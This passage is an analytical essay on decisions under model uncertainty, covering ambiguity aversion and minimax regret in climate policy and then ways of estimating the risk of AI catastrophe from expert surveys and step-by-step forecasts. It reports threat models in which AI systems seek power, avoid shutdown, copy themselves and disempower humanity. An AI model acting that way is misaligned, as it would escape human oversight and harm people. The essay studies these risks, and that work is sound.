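Jensen and Traeger found a very small effect. Raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 increased the social cost of carbon in 2015 by less than $4. Their planner also uses a version of DICE, but learns from experience. Each year the planner observes the temperature, revises the estimate of climate sensitivity and adjusts the policy, knowing that later planners will do the same. Learning is slow because the weather varies from year to year, but it speeds up as carbon accumulates and the warming becomes easier to distinguish from the noise.

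The effect became large when Jensen and Traeger moved the planner away from the best path. With far more carbon in the air and greater uncertainty about climate sensitivity, ambiguity aversion raised the social cost by almost 150%. They therefore think earlier studies found large effects partly because those studies fixed the policy in advance, as Millner and colleagues did. If a bad model turns out to be right, the future is very bad when emissions follow a set path whatever people discover, but not when governments respond to the discovery.

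*Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) models a planner who doesn't know the threshold beyond which the climate changes abruptly. Aversion to this ambiguity raised the best carbon tax, but again "only by a small amount".

Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what later governments will learn and do. Barnett and colleagues left learning out, citing a 2007 observation that the range of climate projections had hardly narrowed in thirty years. Jensen and Traeger report that the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity has since narrowed, from 1.5°C to 4.5°C in its fifth report to 2.5°C to 4°C in its sixth. But learning helps only if governments act on it, and Jensen and Traeger assume that they always respond in the best possible way. Their planner also starts with a normal distribution for climate sensitivity, and they acknowledge that fat tails could make the effect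 larger.

For the same reason, their reassuring result applies to only some of the dangers from AI. If early accidents show that systems are more dangerous than people thought, governments can tighten the rules, so today's policy needs little extra allowance for ambiguity. The result doesn't apply if the first serious failure causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to change the policy.

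### Testing policies before agreeing on probabilities

All of these calculations need weights for the models, even if the planner then distrusts them. Robust decision making puts off the argument about weights. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book that the research organisation RAND published in 2003. In outline, analysts work through these steps:

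1. They agree with the people making the decision on what counts as success, and list some candidate policies.
2. They create a large number of possible futures by varying everything that is in dispute, including the structure of the models.
3. They run each policy in each future.
4. They look for futures in which a promising policy does badly, and work out what those futures have in common.
5. They revise the policy to cope with those futures, often by adding a signal that would trigger a change of course, and test it again.

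Probabilities can come in at the end. Once the analysts know in which futures a policy fails, the decision-makers can ask how likely those futures would have to be before they should choose a different policy. This is usually easier to answer than how likely those futures are.

Analysts also need a way to compare policies that do well in different futures. Many use regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. The next table shows the losses from three climate policies under two models, in arbitrary units. The losses include both climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

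| Policy | Loss if the mild model is right | Loss if the severe model is right | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 2 | 30 | 16 | 10 |
| Medium cuts | 8 | 25 | 16.5 | 6 |
| Fast cuts | 16 | 20 | 18 | 14 |

If the severe model is right, slow cuts lose 30 and fast cuts lose 20, so choosing slow cuts has a regret of 10. If the mild model is right, fast cuts lose 16 and slow cuts lose 2, so choosing fast cuts has a regret of 14. Medium cuts are never the best choice in hindsight, but their regret is never more than 6.

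Three reasonable rules lead to three different policies here. Averaging the models with equal weights favors slow cuts, and minimax regret favors medium cuts. Maximin favors fast cuts because their worst-case loss, 20, is the smallest of any policy. Minimax regret is less pessimistic than maximin in this case because it also counts the money wasted on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

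A government that dislikes all three rules can still use the table. Slow cuts have the lowest average loss if the probability of the severe model is below about 55%, medium cuts if it is between about 55% and 62%, and fast cuts if it is higher. The government only has to judge which of these ranges the probability falls in.

### A hundred policies in a hundred futures

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied the method to climate policy on a large scale. They built their models from published parts:

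- five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions
- two models of how the climate responds
- two assumptions about when the world can start to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits, 2050 or 2100
- five formulas for the damage from warming

These combine into 100 models. Many of the parts also contain uncertain numbers with published probability distributions. Rennels and colleagues averaged over those distributions and used regret only for the choice between models, where they thought nobody had good probabilities.

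For each model, they calculated the path of emission cuts with the highest expected welfare, which produced 100 candidate policies. They then ran every policy in every model, for 10,000 combinations, and recorded the regret in each. A policy has zero regret in the model it was designed for. They considered the policy with the smallest maximum regret the most robust.

The robust policy cuts net emissions to zero by 2050 and then quickly begins to remove carbon dioxide from the air. It is stricter than most of the other candidates. About 80% of the candidates do not reach zero until after 2050, and 30% not until after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also calculated which policy does best on average when all 100 models have equal weight. That policy reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the robust one.

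The robust policy does most to prevent the highest temperatures. Peak warming averages 2.6°C across all 10,000 combinations and ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C, but under the robust policy it averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C. These figures are averages within each model, so unlucky values of the uncertain numbers could still produce more warming.

Fast cuts do well because emitting too much carbon causes much more regret than emitting too little. Rennels and colleagues compared policies that emit about 500 billion tons of carbon too much, roughly fifty years of fossil-fuel emissions at the present rate, with policies that emit about 500 billion tons too little. Emitting too much caused about four times as much regret on average, and the largest regret it caused was about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little.

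Most of this difference comes from one of the five damage formulas. In the other four, warming reduces output in a given year, and the economy can recover afterwards. In the fifth, which the economist Marshall Burke and his colleagues published in 2015, warming affects the growth rate, so the losses build up. If warming makes each year's output 0.5% lower, people a century from now are 0.5% poorer, but if it lowers growth from 2% a year to 1.5%, they are 39% poorer. Nearly all of the highest regrets occur in futures where damage lasts in this way. Optimism about future emissions is also risky, because a policy designed for a world where emissions fall by themselves does badly if they don't.

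Economists still disagree about whether warming has a lasting effect on growth. Burke's formula also implies implausibly large gains from warming for cold countries by the twenty-second century. Before the models end in 2300, the gains in places such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland can reach thousands of times normal output. Rennels and colleagues therefore capped gains at 500% of output, while losses cannot exceed 100%. As in Weitzman's theorem, the answer depends heavily on a part of the model for which there is no historical evidence.

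### Is regret responsible for the faster cuts?

Minimax regret depends on the single worst case for each policy, so Rennels and colleagues also tried a milder rule, choosing the candidate policy with the lowest average regret. That policy also reaches zero emissions in 2050 and closely follows the robust policy until then, but it waits several decades longer before removing more carbon dioxide than is emitted. They concluded that the result does not depend much on how regret is measured, especially in the near term.

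But choosing the lowest average regret is the same as choosing the highest average welfare. In the table of three policies, the average regrets are 5, 5.5 and 7. Each is 11 less than the policy's average loss, because the best achievable losses are 2 and 20, which average 11 whichever policy the government chooses. Ranking the policies by average regret therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average loss. With 100 equally weighted models, minimizing average regret should lead to the equal-weighting policy, or one very close to it.

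Instead, the two policies reach zero nearly thirty years apart. The gap must come from how Rennels and colleagues found them. They let the equal-weighting policy follow any feasible path, but chose the policy with the lowest average regret from the 100 candidates, each designed for one model. So a gap of this size can arise without any special aversion to regret, and the same difference in method may explain part of the gap between the robust policy and the equal-weighting policy. The unequal cost of the two mistakes is stronger evidence for fast cuts, because it doesn't depend on comparing dates.

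The result held at a higher discount rate. Most of the policies became less strict, but the robust policy was still strict and emitting too much was still the more costly mistake. Rennels and colleagues expect a high enough rate would weaken the asymmetry, since it would give less weight to the distant damages that cause it. Their policies also never change in response to new information, which Jensen and Traeger found to be very important.

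### The ranking depends on what is on the list

Under minimax regret, adding an option can change which of the old options is best, even if nobody wants the new one. This is a well-known oddity of the rule. Suppose we add a fourth policy, an emergency programme that loses 40 if the mild model is right and 10 if the severe model is right. Its average loss, worst-case loss and maximum regret are the highest of the four. But it lowers the best achievable loss under the severe model from 20 to 10, which raises the regret of each other policy under that model by 10.

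| Policy | Regret if the mild model is right | Regret if the severe model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Medium cuts | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Fast cuts | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Emergency programme | 38 | 0 | 38 |

Fast cuts have now replaced medium cuts as the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A government could therefore switch from medium to fast cuts because of a programme it has no intention of starting. Averaging and maximin still rank the original three policies as they did before, because the losses from those policies have not changed.

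The study by Rennels and colleagues is less exposed to the problem than the example, because it measured regret against the best path that its limits allow under each model. Adding another path within those limits cannot change the regret of the existing ones, but changing the limits can. For instance, the study assumed that the world can cut its emissions by at most 2.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide more each year. If faster cuts were possible, the best achievable result under the severe models would improve, and every policy would be judged against that better result.

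The choice of which models to include matters even more under minimax regret than under equal weighting. One additional model among 100 has about 1% of the influence under equal weighting, but it can decide the outcome alone under minimax regret, because that rule ranks each policy only by its largest regret in any model. Minimax regret also uses no weights, so nobody can reduce a far-fetched model's influence by giving it a low one.

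Minimax regret brings back Pascal's mugging in another form. If a mugger's story gets onto the list of models and threatens a large enough loss, the policy that avoids that loss has the smallest maximum regret, however improbable the story is. To prevent this, analysts have to exclude some models as too implausible, which is a rough judgement of probability. Minimax regret therefore replaces 100 debatable weights with 100 decisions about whether to include a model. Those decisions may be easier for experts to agree on, and the approach works reasonably well when every model comes from published research, as it does here. It would be harder to apply to AI, which has no similar collection of tested models.

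Smooth ambiguity copes better with an unlikely model of moderate harm, because its formula still weights each model by its probability. In the two-model example, if the planner gives the worse model a probability of 1% instead of 50%, a coefficient of 0.2 makes that model count as though its probability were about 5%. But the exponential function greatly magnifies large losses. If the worse model's expected utility were −50 instead of −9, its effective weight would be 99.5%, so this planner too would be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging if the threatened outcome were bad enough.

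### When caution is the more ambiguous choice

Millner and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion can favour either larger or smaller emissions cuts. In their analysis, a planner who becomes more averse to ambiguity moves towards policies whose expected utilities differ less from one model to another. If cutting emissions helps most under the models in which people are worst off, further cuts narrow these differences, so the planner cuts more. The planner cuts less if the benefits are greatest under models in which people are already well off, because further cuts would then widen the differences.

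The planner with a coefficient of 0.2 illustrates both cases. Suppose the models disagree about climate damage, and cuts would change the expected utilities under the two models from −1 and −9 to −2 and −8. The average is still −5, but the planner values the outcome at −5.9 with the cuts and −6.5 without them, and so makes the cuts. Next suppose the models agree about the damage but disagree about the cost of the cuts. Doing nothing gives −5 under both models, while cutting gives −1 if the technology turns out to be cheap and −9 if it is expensive. The average is again −5 either way, but the planner values cutting at −6.5 and doing nothing at −5, and so refuses the cuts.

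Millner and colleagues thought the first case was closer to the truth about the climate. On the highest estimates, a very ambitious target might cost about 10% of world output, which they compared to a single year of a recession twice as deep as the one after 2008. They expected this cost to seem small compared with the damage if climate sensitivity is above 6°C.

More recent work suggests that ambiguity about costs still matters. Peixin Liu and colleagues built a model with all three kinds of ambiguity, and TranSpread's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) gives the main results. In this model, the best policy without ambiguity cuts emissions by 51.5% compared with business as usual.

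| What the planner finds ambiguous | Best cut in emissions | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% | – |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.9% | +5.4 |
| Damage from warming | 54.1% | +2.6 |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 48.8% | −2.7 |

Ambiguity about costs reduced the emissions cuts by about as much as ambiguity about damage increased them. Only ambiguity about climate sensitivity had a clearly larger effect. Liu and colleagues also found that the best cut can fall sharply, even to zero, if the planner believes others have overstated the warming or the damage.

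Investors, like governments, can be averse to ambiguity. *Green Ambiguity* (Carli, 2025) describes investors who are unsure how productive clean technology will be and plan for a pessimistic case. When they lose confidence in the technology, they can move their money into polluting industries, which raises emissions in the short term.

The main gap in the evidence from Rennels and colleagues is the narrow range of cost estimates. They used five formulas for damage but only two versions of the costs, both taken from DICE and differing in when the world can start removing carbon dioxide on a large scale. They say that few suitable cost formulas were available. Their models therefore include many more ways for slow cuts to go badly wrong than for fast cuts to do so. More variety in the costs might reduce the fifteenfold difference in the largest regret, but it probably would not reverse it,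 because wasted spending on clean energy does not build up from year to year as lost growth does.

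## A six-step estimate of AI catastrophe, recalculated with uncertain steps

Nobody has a tested model of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters often break the question into steps, judge the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. A well-known 2021 estimate of this kind came to about 5%. In 2022 a critic took a similar chain of six steps, allowed for uncertainty about each one, and reported 1.6%. That low figure comes mostly from the choice of average, so it is weak evidence that uncertainty reduces the case for concern.

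### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

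| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
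| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not kill everyone.

These figures are one person's judgement in 2021, and by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He had already called the original figure unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and when he put low and high guesses into every step, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, somebody with no strong incentive might build such a system out of scientific curiosity. He thought such cases might add a percentage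 point or two.

The probabilities can be multiplied even though the steps are connected, because each one already assumes the earlier steps. But Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to take that assumption seriously. Someone who really imagined a world where AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage in pursuit of power might give the next step more than 40%. People may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case every extra step lowers the product. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. He doubted that this removed much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

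### A method from the search for alien life

The critic borrowed a method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The physicist Enrico Fermi had asked why we see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Astronomers usually estimate how many there should be by multiplying factors such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of those planets with life.

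Sandberg and colleagues gave a simplified example in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, are multiplied to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of 1 in a billion per star, or 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty sky looks like a paradox. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because some draws contain several very small factors, whose product is so small that even 100 billion stars produce no civilisations.

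Both calculations give an expected 100 civilisations, because a few very crowded galaxies balance the empty ones. Including the uncertainty changed the chance of an empty galaxy, which is what Fermi's question was about.

For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of each factor. They picked one estimate per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. Each result is a synthetic estimate that combines different researchers' opinions, and perhaps none of them held it. The mean was 53 million civilisations in the galaxy, yet 30% of the synthetic estimates were below one.

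### Five thousand mixed forecasts

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, applied this method to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). Bates posted the essay under the name Froolow and entered it in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It had said that an estimate below 3% would greatly change its plans.

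Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. For the survey, Bates assumed that somebody invents AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude disasters that people deliberately order an AI to cause. Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts, in which each answer could come from a different respondent.

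About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Their simple mean was 9.65%, but Bates used the geometric mean of odds for the headline estimate, which was 1.6%. This method converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

Many forecasts were low because a single low answer can make the whole product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that people who work on AI risk had overestimated the danger because they reason badly about chains of uncertain steps.

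### Why the mean survives

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, independently of the other.

| First step | Second step | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The four cases are equally likely, and their mean is 0.25. Ignoring the uncertainty and using the average, 0.5, for both steps also gives 0.25. But the median is only 0.09, and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of 0.125. Three of the four cases have a risk below the mean because the fourth is far above it.

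The pattern is stronger in longer chains. With six such steps, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%. More than half of the mean comes from the one case in 64 where all six probabilities are high, which makes the risk 53%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, shows the same thing with Carlsmith's figures. As the uncertainty about each step grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moves. The covariance formula used for probability and severity explains why the mean is stable. If the steps are independent, the mean risk is the product of their mean probabilities, however uncertain each step is.

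In the Fermi paradox, whether we are alone depends on how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation, and uncertainty increases that share. The probability of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, is the average risk over all the worlds we might be in, as in Howard's result. A large share of low-risk worlds doesn't lower that average if the remaining worlds are dangerous enough to offset them.

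The effect on the median also reverses if the steps are ones needed for survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose that humanity survives only if two things go right, each with a probability equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The mean chance of survival is 25%, so the mean risk is 75%, the same as if each probability were known to be 0.5. But the median chance of survival is 9%, which makes the median risk 91%. Anyone who goes by the median would conclude that uncertainty makes AI more dangerous. Uncertainty about the steps can't make AI both safer and more dangerous, so a falling median is no evidence that the risk is low.

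### Betting odds and pooled opinions

Readers of the essay objected that nobody should bet at the odds Bates's average implies. One of them described a bet on two coins, one fair and the other equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The bettor wins $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is therefore 1% or 49%, averaging 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, so a bettor who relied on it would expect to lose about $11 and would turn down a good bet.

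Bates's own results lead to the same conclusion. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than the 1.6% Bates reported for all worlds together.

Bates replied that any single number is misleading here and that the essay's main point was the distribution. The geometric mean of odds is a legitimate way to pool the forecasts of several experts. A forecaster who says 99.99% allows for a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and one who says 99% allows for 1 in 100, but a simple mean treats the two answers as almost identical. In two large comparisons, pooling by odds gave more accurate forecasts than the simple mean or the median. One advocate of the method still recommends the simple mean when the inputs are models with incompatible assumptions, since at most one can be right.

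One could therefore pool the experts' answers to each step by odds and then take the simple mean over possible worlds, but this does not give 1.6%. The table shows the estimates from Bates's survey when the averaging comes at different stages.

| What goes into the average | Geometric mean of odds | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| The 5,000 synthetic forecasts | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| The product of each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |
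| The answers to each step, before multiplying | 18.7% | 9.7% |

Pooling by odds gives the lowest figure in the table when done after multiplying the steps and the highest when done before, because it gives extra weight to probabilities near 0% or 100%. Most answers to the separate steps are above 50%, and some are near certainty, such as 99.9%, so pooling them raises the result, whereas most of the products are small and some are near zero, so pooling them lowers it. The simple mean of the synthetic forecasts is almost the same as the product of the simple means for the steps, as expected from the covariance formula, so it could have been found without running 5,000 simulations.

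Pooling by odds is also very sensitive to extreme answers. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled result 0%, so Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. When a reader suggested dropping the most extreme answers, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth at each step, which raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Optimists and pessimists

The mean forecast equals the product of the steps' average probabilities only if the uncertainties about the steps are independent. Mixing different people's answers at random makes them independent in the calculation, even if they aren't in reality. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and a pessimist gives each 99%. Their own forecasts are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the average for each step is 54.5%, and the mean forecast is 54.5% to the sixth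 power, or 2.6%. The mean falls because most of the mixed forecasts are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, although neither respondent held such a view.

The same thing happened in the survey, to a lesser extent. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers, the simple mean of the products was 17.3%, nearly twice the mean of the mixed forecasts. The difference is roughly what the covariance contributes.

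Whether to keep that covariance depends on where it comes from. A respondent might give several steps a low probability because they think AI will improve slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, and mixing loses that information. But if some respondents tend to choose low numbers and others high ones, mixing removes a bias. Bates found only modest correlations between the answers, mostly involving the step about how hard safe systems are to build, and considered an error of about 50% tolerable when the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Still, an error of that size means the expected harm could be almost twice as large.

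The survey also asked respondents for the overall risk directly. Those answers, pooled by odds, came to 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% that their estimates for the six steps gave with the same kind of average. Perhaps the respondents did not realise how small the product of six probabilities can be. Or they may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out, as Carlsmith did when he called his product a lower bound.

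### Four layers of safety

Other chains of steps give other answers. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, asked how humanity might survive and found four main ways:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, which is known as alignment.
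- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity, which they call oversight.

They treated these as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Their estimates cover a few thousand years and count near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction. If each layer has an even chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance of working gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets 66%. The optimist and pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each layer fails, and by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of destruction.

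Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires so much confidence that the layers will work. If someone gives the first two layers together an 80% chance of working, they have to give the last two together at least a 75% chance to keep the risk at or below 5%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objected that the layers overlap. The best way to oversee powerful AI will probably be to use other AI, and this works only if that AI is aligned. Marco Grossi therefore divided oversight equally into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%. The probability of destruction becomes

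0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi describes this as roughly a 33% increase, but it is a 50% increase. When he added a third kind of oversight, a ban on the research, the figure reached 10.4%.

A defender of the original figure can answer that the 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed. Anyone who had thought about that assumption would have allowed for the overlap. Grossi's correction applies to people who chose 50% because they had no idea what the probability was, and he acknowledges that spreading probability evenly in this way is controversial.

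Grossi's second objection, which is harder to answer, concerns survival stories nobody has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues had suggested that one could add a fifth layer for these. If that layer has an even chance of working, the risk halves from 6.25% to 3.125%. If it contains four separate stories, each with an even chance of working, the risk falls to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many such stories there are, and Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a number or even a range.

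Unknown layers of safety always lower the risk in this model, because all of them have to fail before humanity is destroyed. Unknown dangers, if there are any, would raise it. For example, if four things must all go right for humanity to survive, each again at even odds, the chance of survival is 6.25% and the risk is 93.75%. The even-odds answer therefore depends almost entirely on how many steps there are and how they are arranged, rather than on evidence about AI.

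*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the dispute over which arrangement is right. The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that many groups may build AGI and that any one of them could cause a catastrophe, so a number of things have to go right. Others reply that humanity has usually survived its dangers without meeting a fixed list of conditions, and might muddle through this one too. Someone unsure between the two should average the risks, as with doubt about a collider's safety argument. With a 90% weight on the four layers and 10% on the opposite arrangement, the risk is

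0.9 × 6.25% + 0.1 × 93.75% = 15%

A fairly small doubt about the structure more than doubles the estimate. Neither of Grossi's refinements to the oversight layer changes it as much.

### Which step to investigate

Bates's distribution is more useful for guiding research than for estimating the risk. Bates separated the synthetic forecasts below 3% from those above 35% and compared their answers. The two groups hardly differed on whether there would be strong incentives to build AGI, but they differed a good deal on whether people could contain an AI that had begun to seek power before it disempowered nearly everyone. The self-described experts also differed most from the whole sample on this step, averaging 76% compared with the sample's 57%.

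Research on some steps could change the estimate much more than research on others. With every step at its survey average, the risk is 18.7%. If we were certain that the incentives will be strong, the risk would rise only to 19.2%, because respondents already put that step at 97%. But if research showed that a power-seeking AI had only a 10% chance of taking over, the risk would fall to 3.3%, and if it showed a 90% chance, the risk would rise to 30%. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, since the two call for different precautions.

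However, a survey that collects single numbers can't show how much of the uncertainty research could resolve. A respondent may give a step a 50% probability because the outcome depends on accidents that nobody can predict, or because nobody has yet done the experiments that would settle it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask respondents what evidence would change their answer, and by how much.

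## Expert estimates of extinction from AI, treated as a range

Surveys that ask people directly how likely AI is to destroy humanity have produced medians from about 0.1% to 25%. The median depends on whom the researchers asked, which outcome they described and what deadline they set. One can average the answers into a single probability, but this has the same difficulties that Bates's survey ran into. The alternative is to keep the whole range and ask what someone who can't narrow it further should do.

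### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting short-range political and economic questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. According to Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Extinction was defined to include a fall in world population below 5,000.

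Neither group persuaded the other much, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who doubted the danger and 11 who were worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the course of the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so their medians represent the two sides of the dispute and are weak evidence of what a typical expert thinks.

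The best source for typical opinion among AI researchers is a much larger survey. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version of their question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers to this version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

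AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that other respondents saw different versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years, and that every version had a median of 5% or 10%. The similar medians suggest that the wording had little effect, but also that respondents weren't estimating precisely, since a risk with no deadline should usually be larger than the risk within a century. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, but a greater willingness to respond among worried researchers doesn't explain the result, because those who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

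The newest expert estimates, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They concern a disaster smaller than extinction, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
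|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.10% |
| 11 concerned experts, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
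| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave a 12% chance of a disaster that kills over 10% of people, and the superforecasters gave about 2%. The 2026 figures are no higher, but they come from a different panel and each assumes a particular speed of progress.

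Estimates are much higher when catastrophe is defined more loosely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel judged 18 of those risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But losses of over $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large.

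The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the 2023 question. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but some people in the field are just as worried. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

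### Why the two sides stay apart

Low estimates could be set aside if they came from people who had never heard the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some evidence of such unfamiliarity. Among 111 AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with safety research. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like their own survival. The experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can switch off and one that expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own.

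The sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's case well, but their estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics also put a 90% probability on AI outperforming people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group put it at 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, while the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly.

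Much of the gap is over timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. A government that cares only about this century therefore faces a 200-fold disagreement, which is much smaller over the next millennium, although the longer-term estimates cover a broader set of harms.

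Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the most useful things to learn would be whether independent testers had found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

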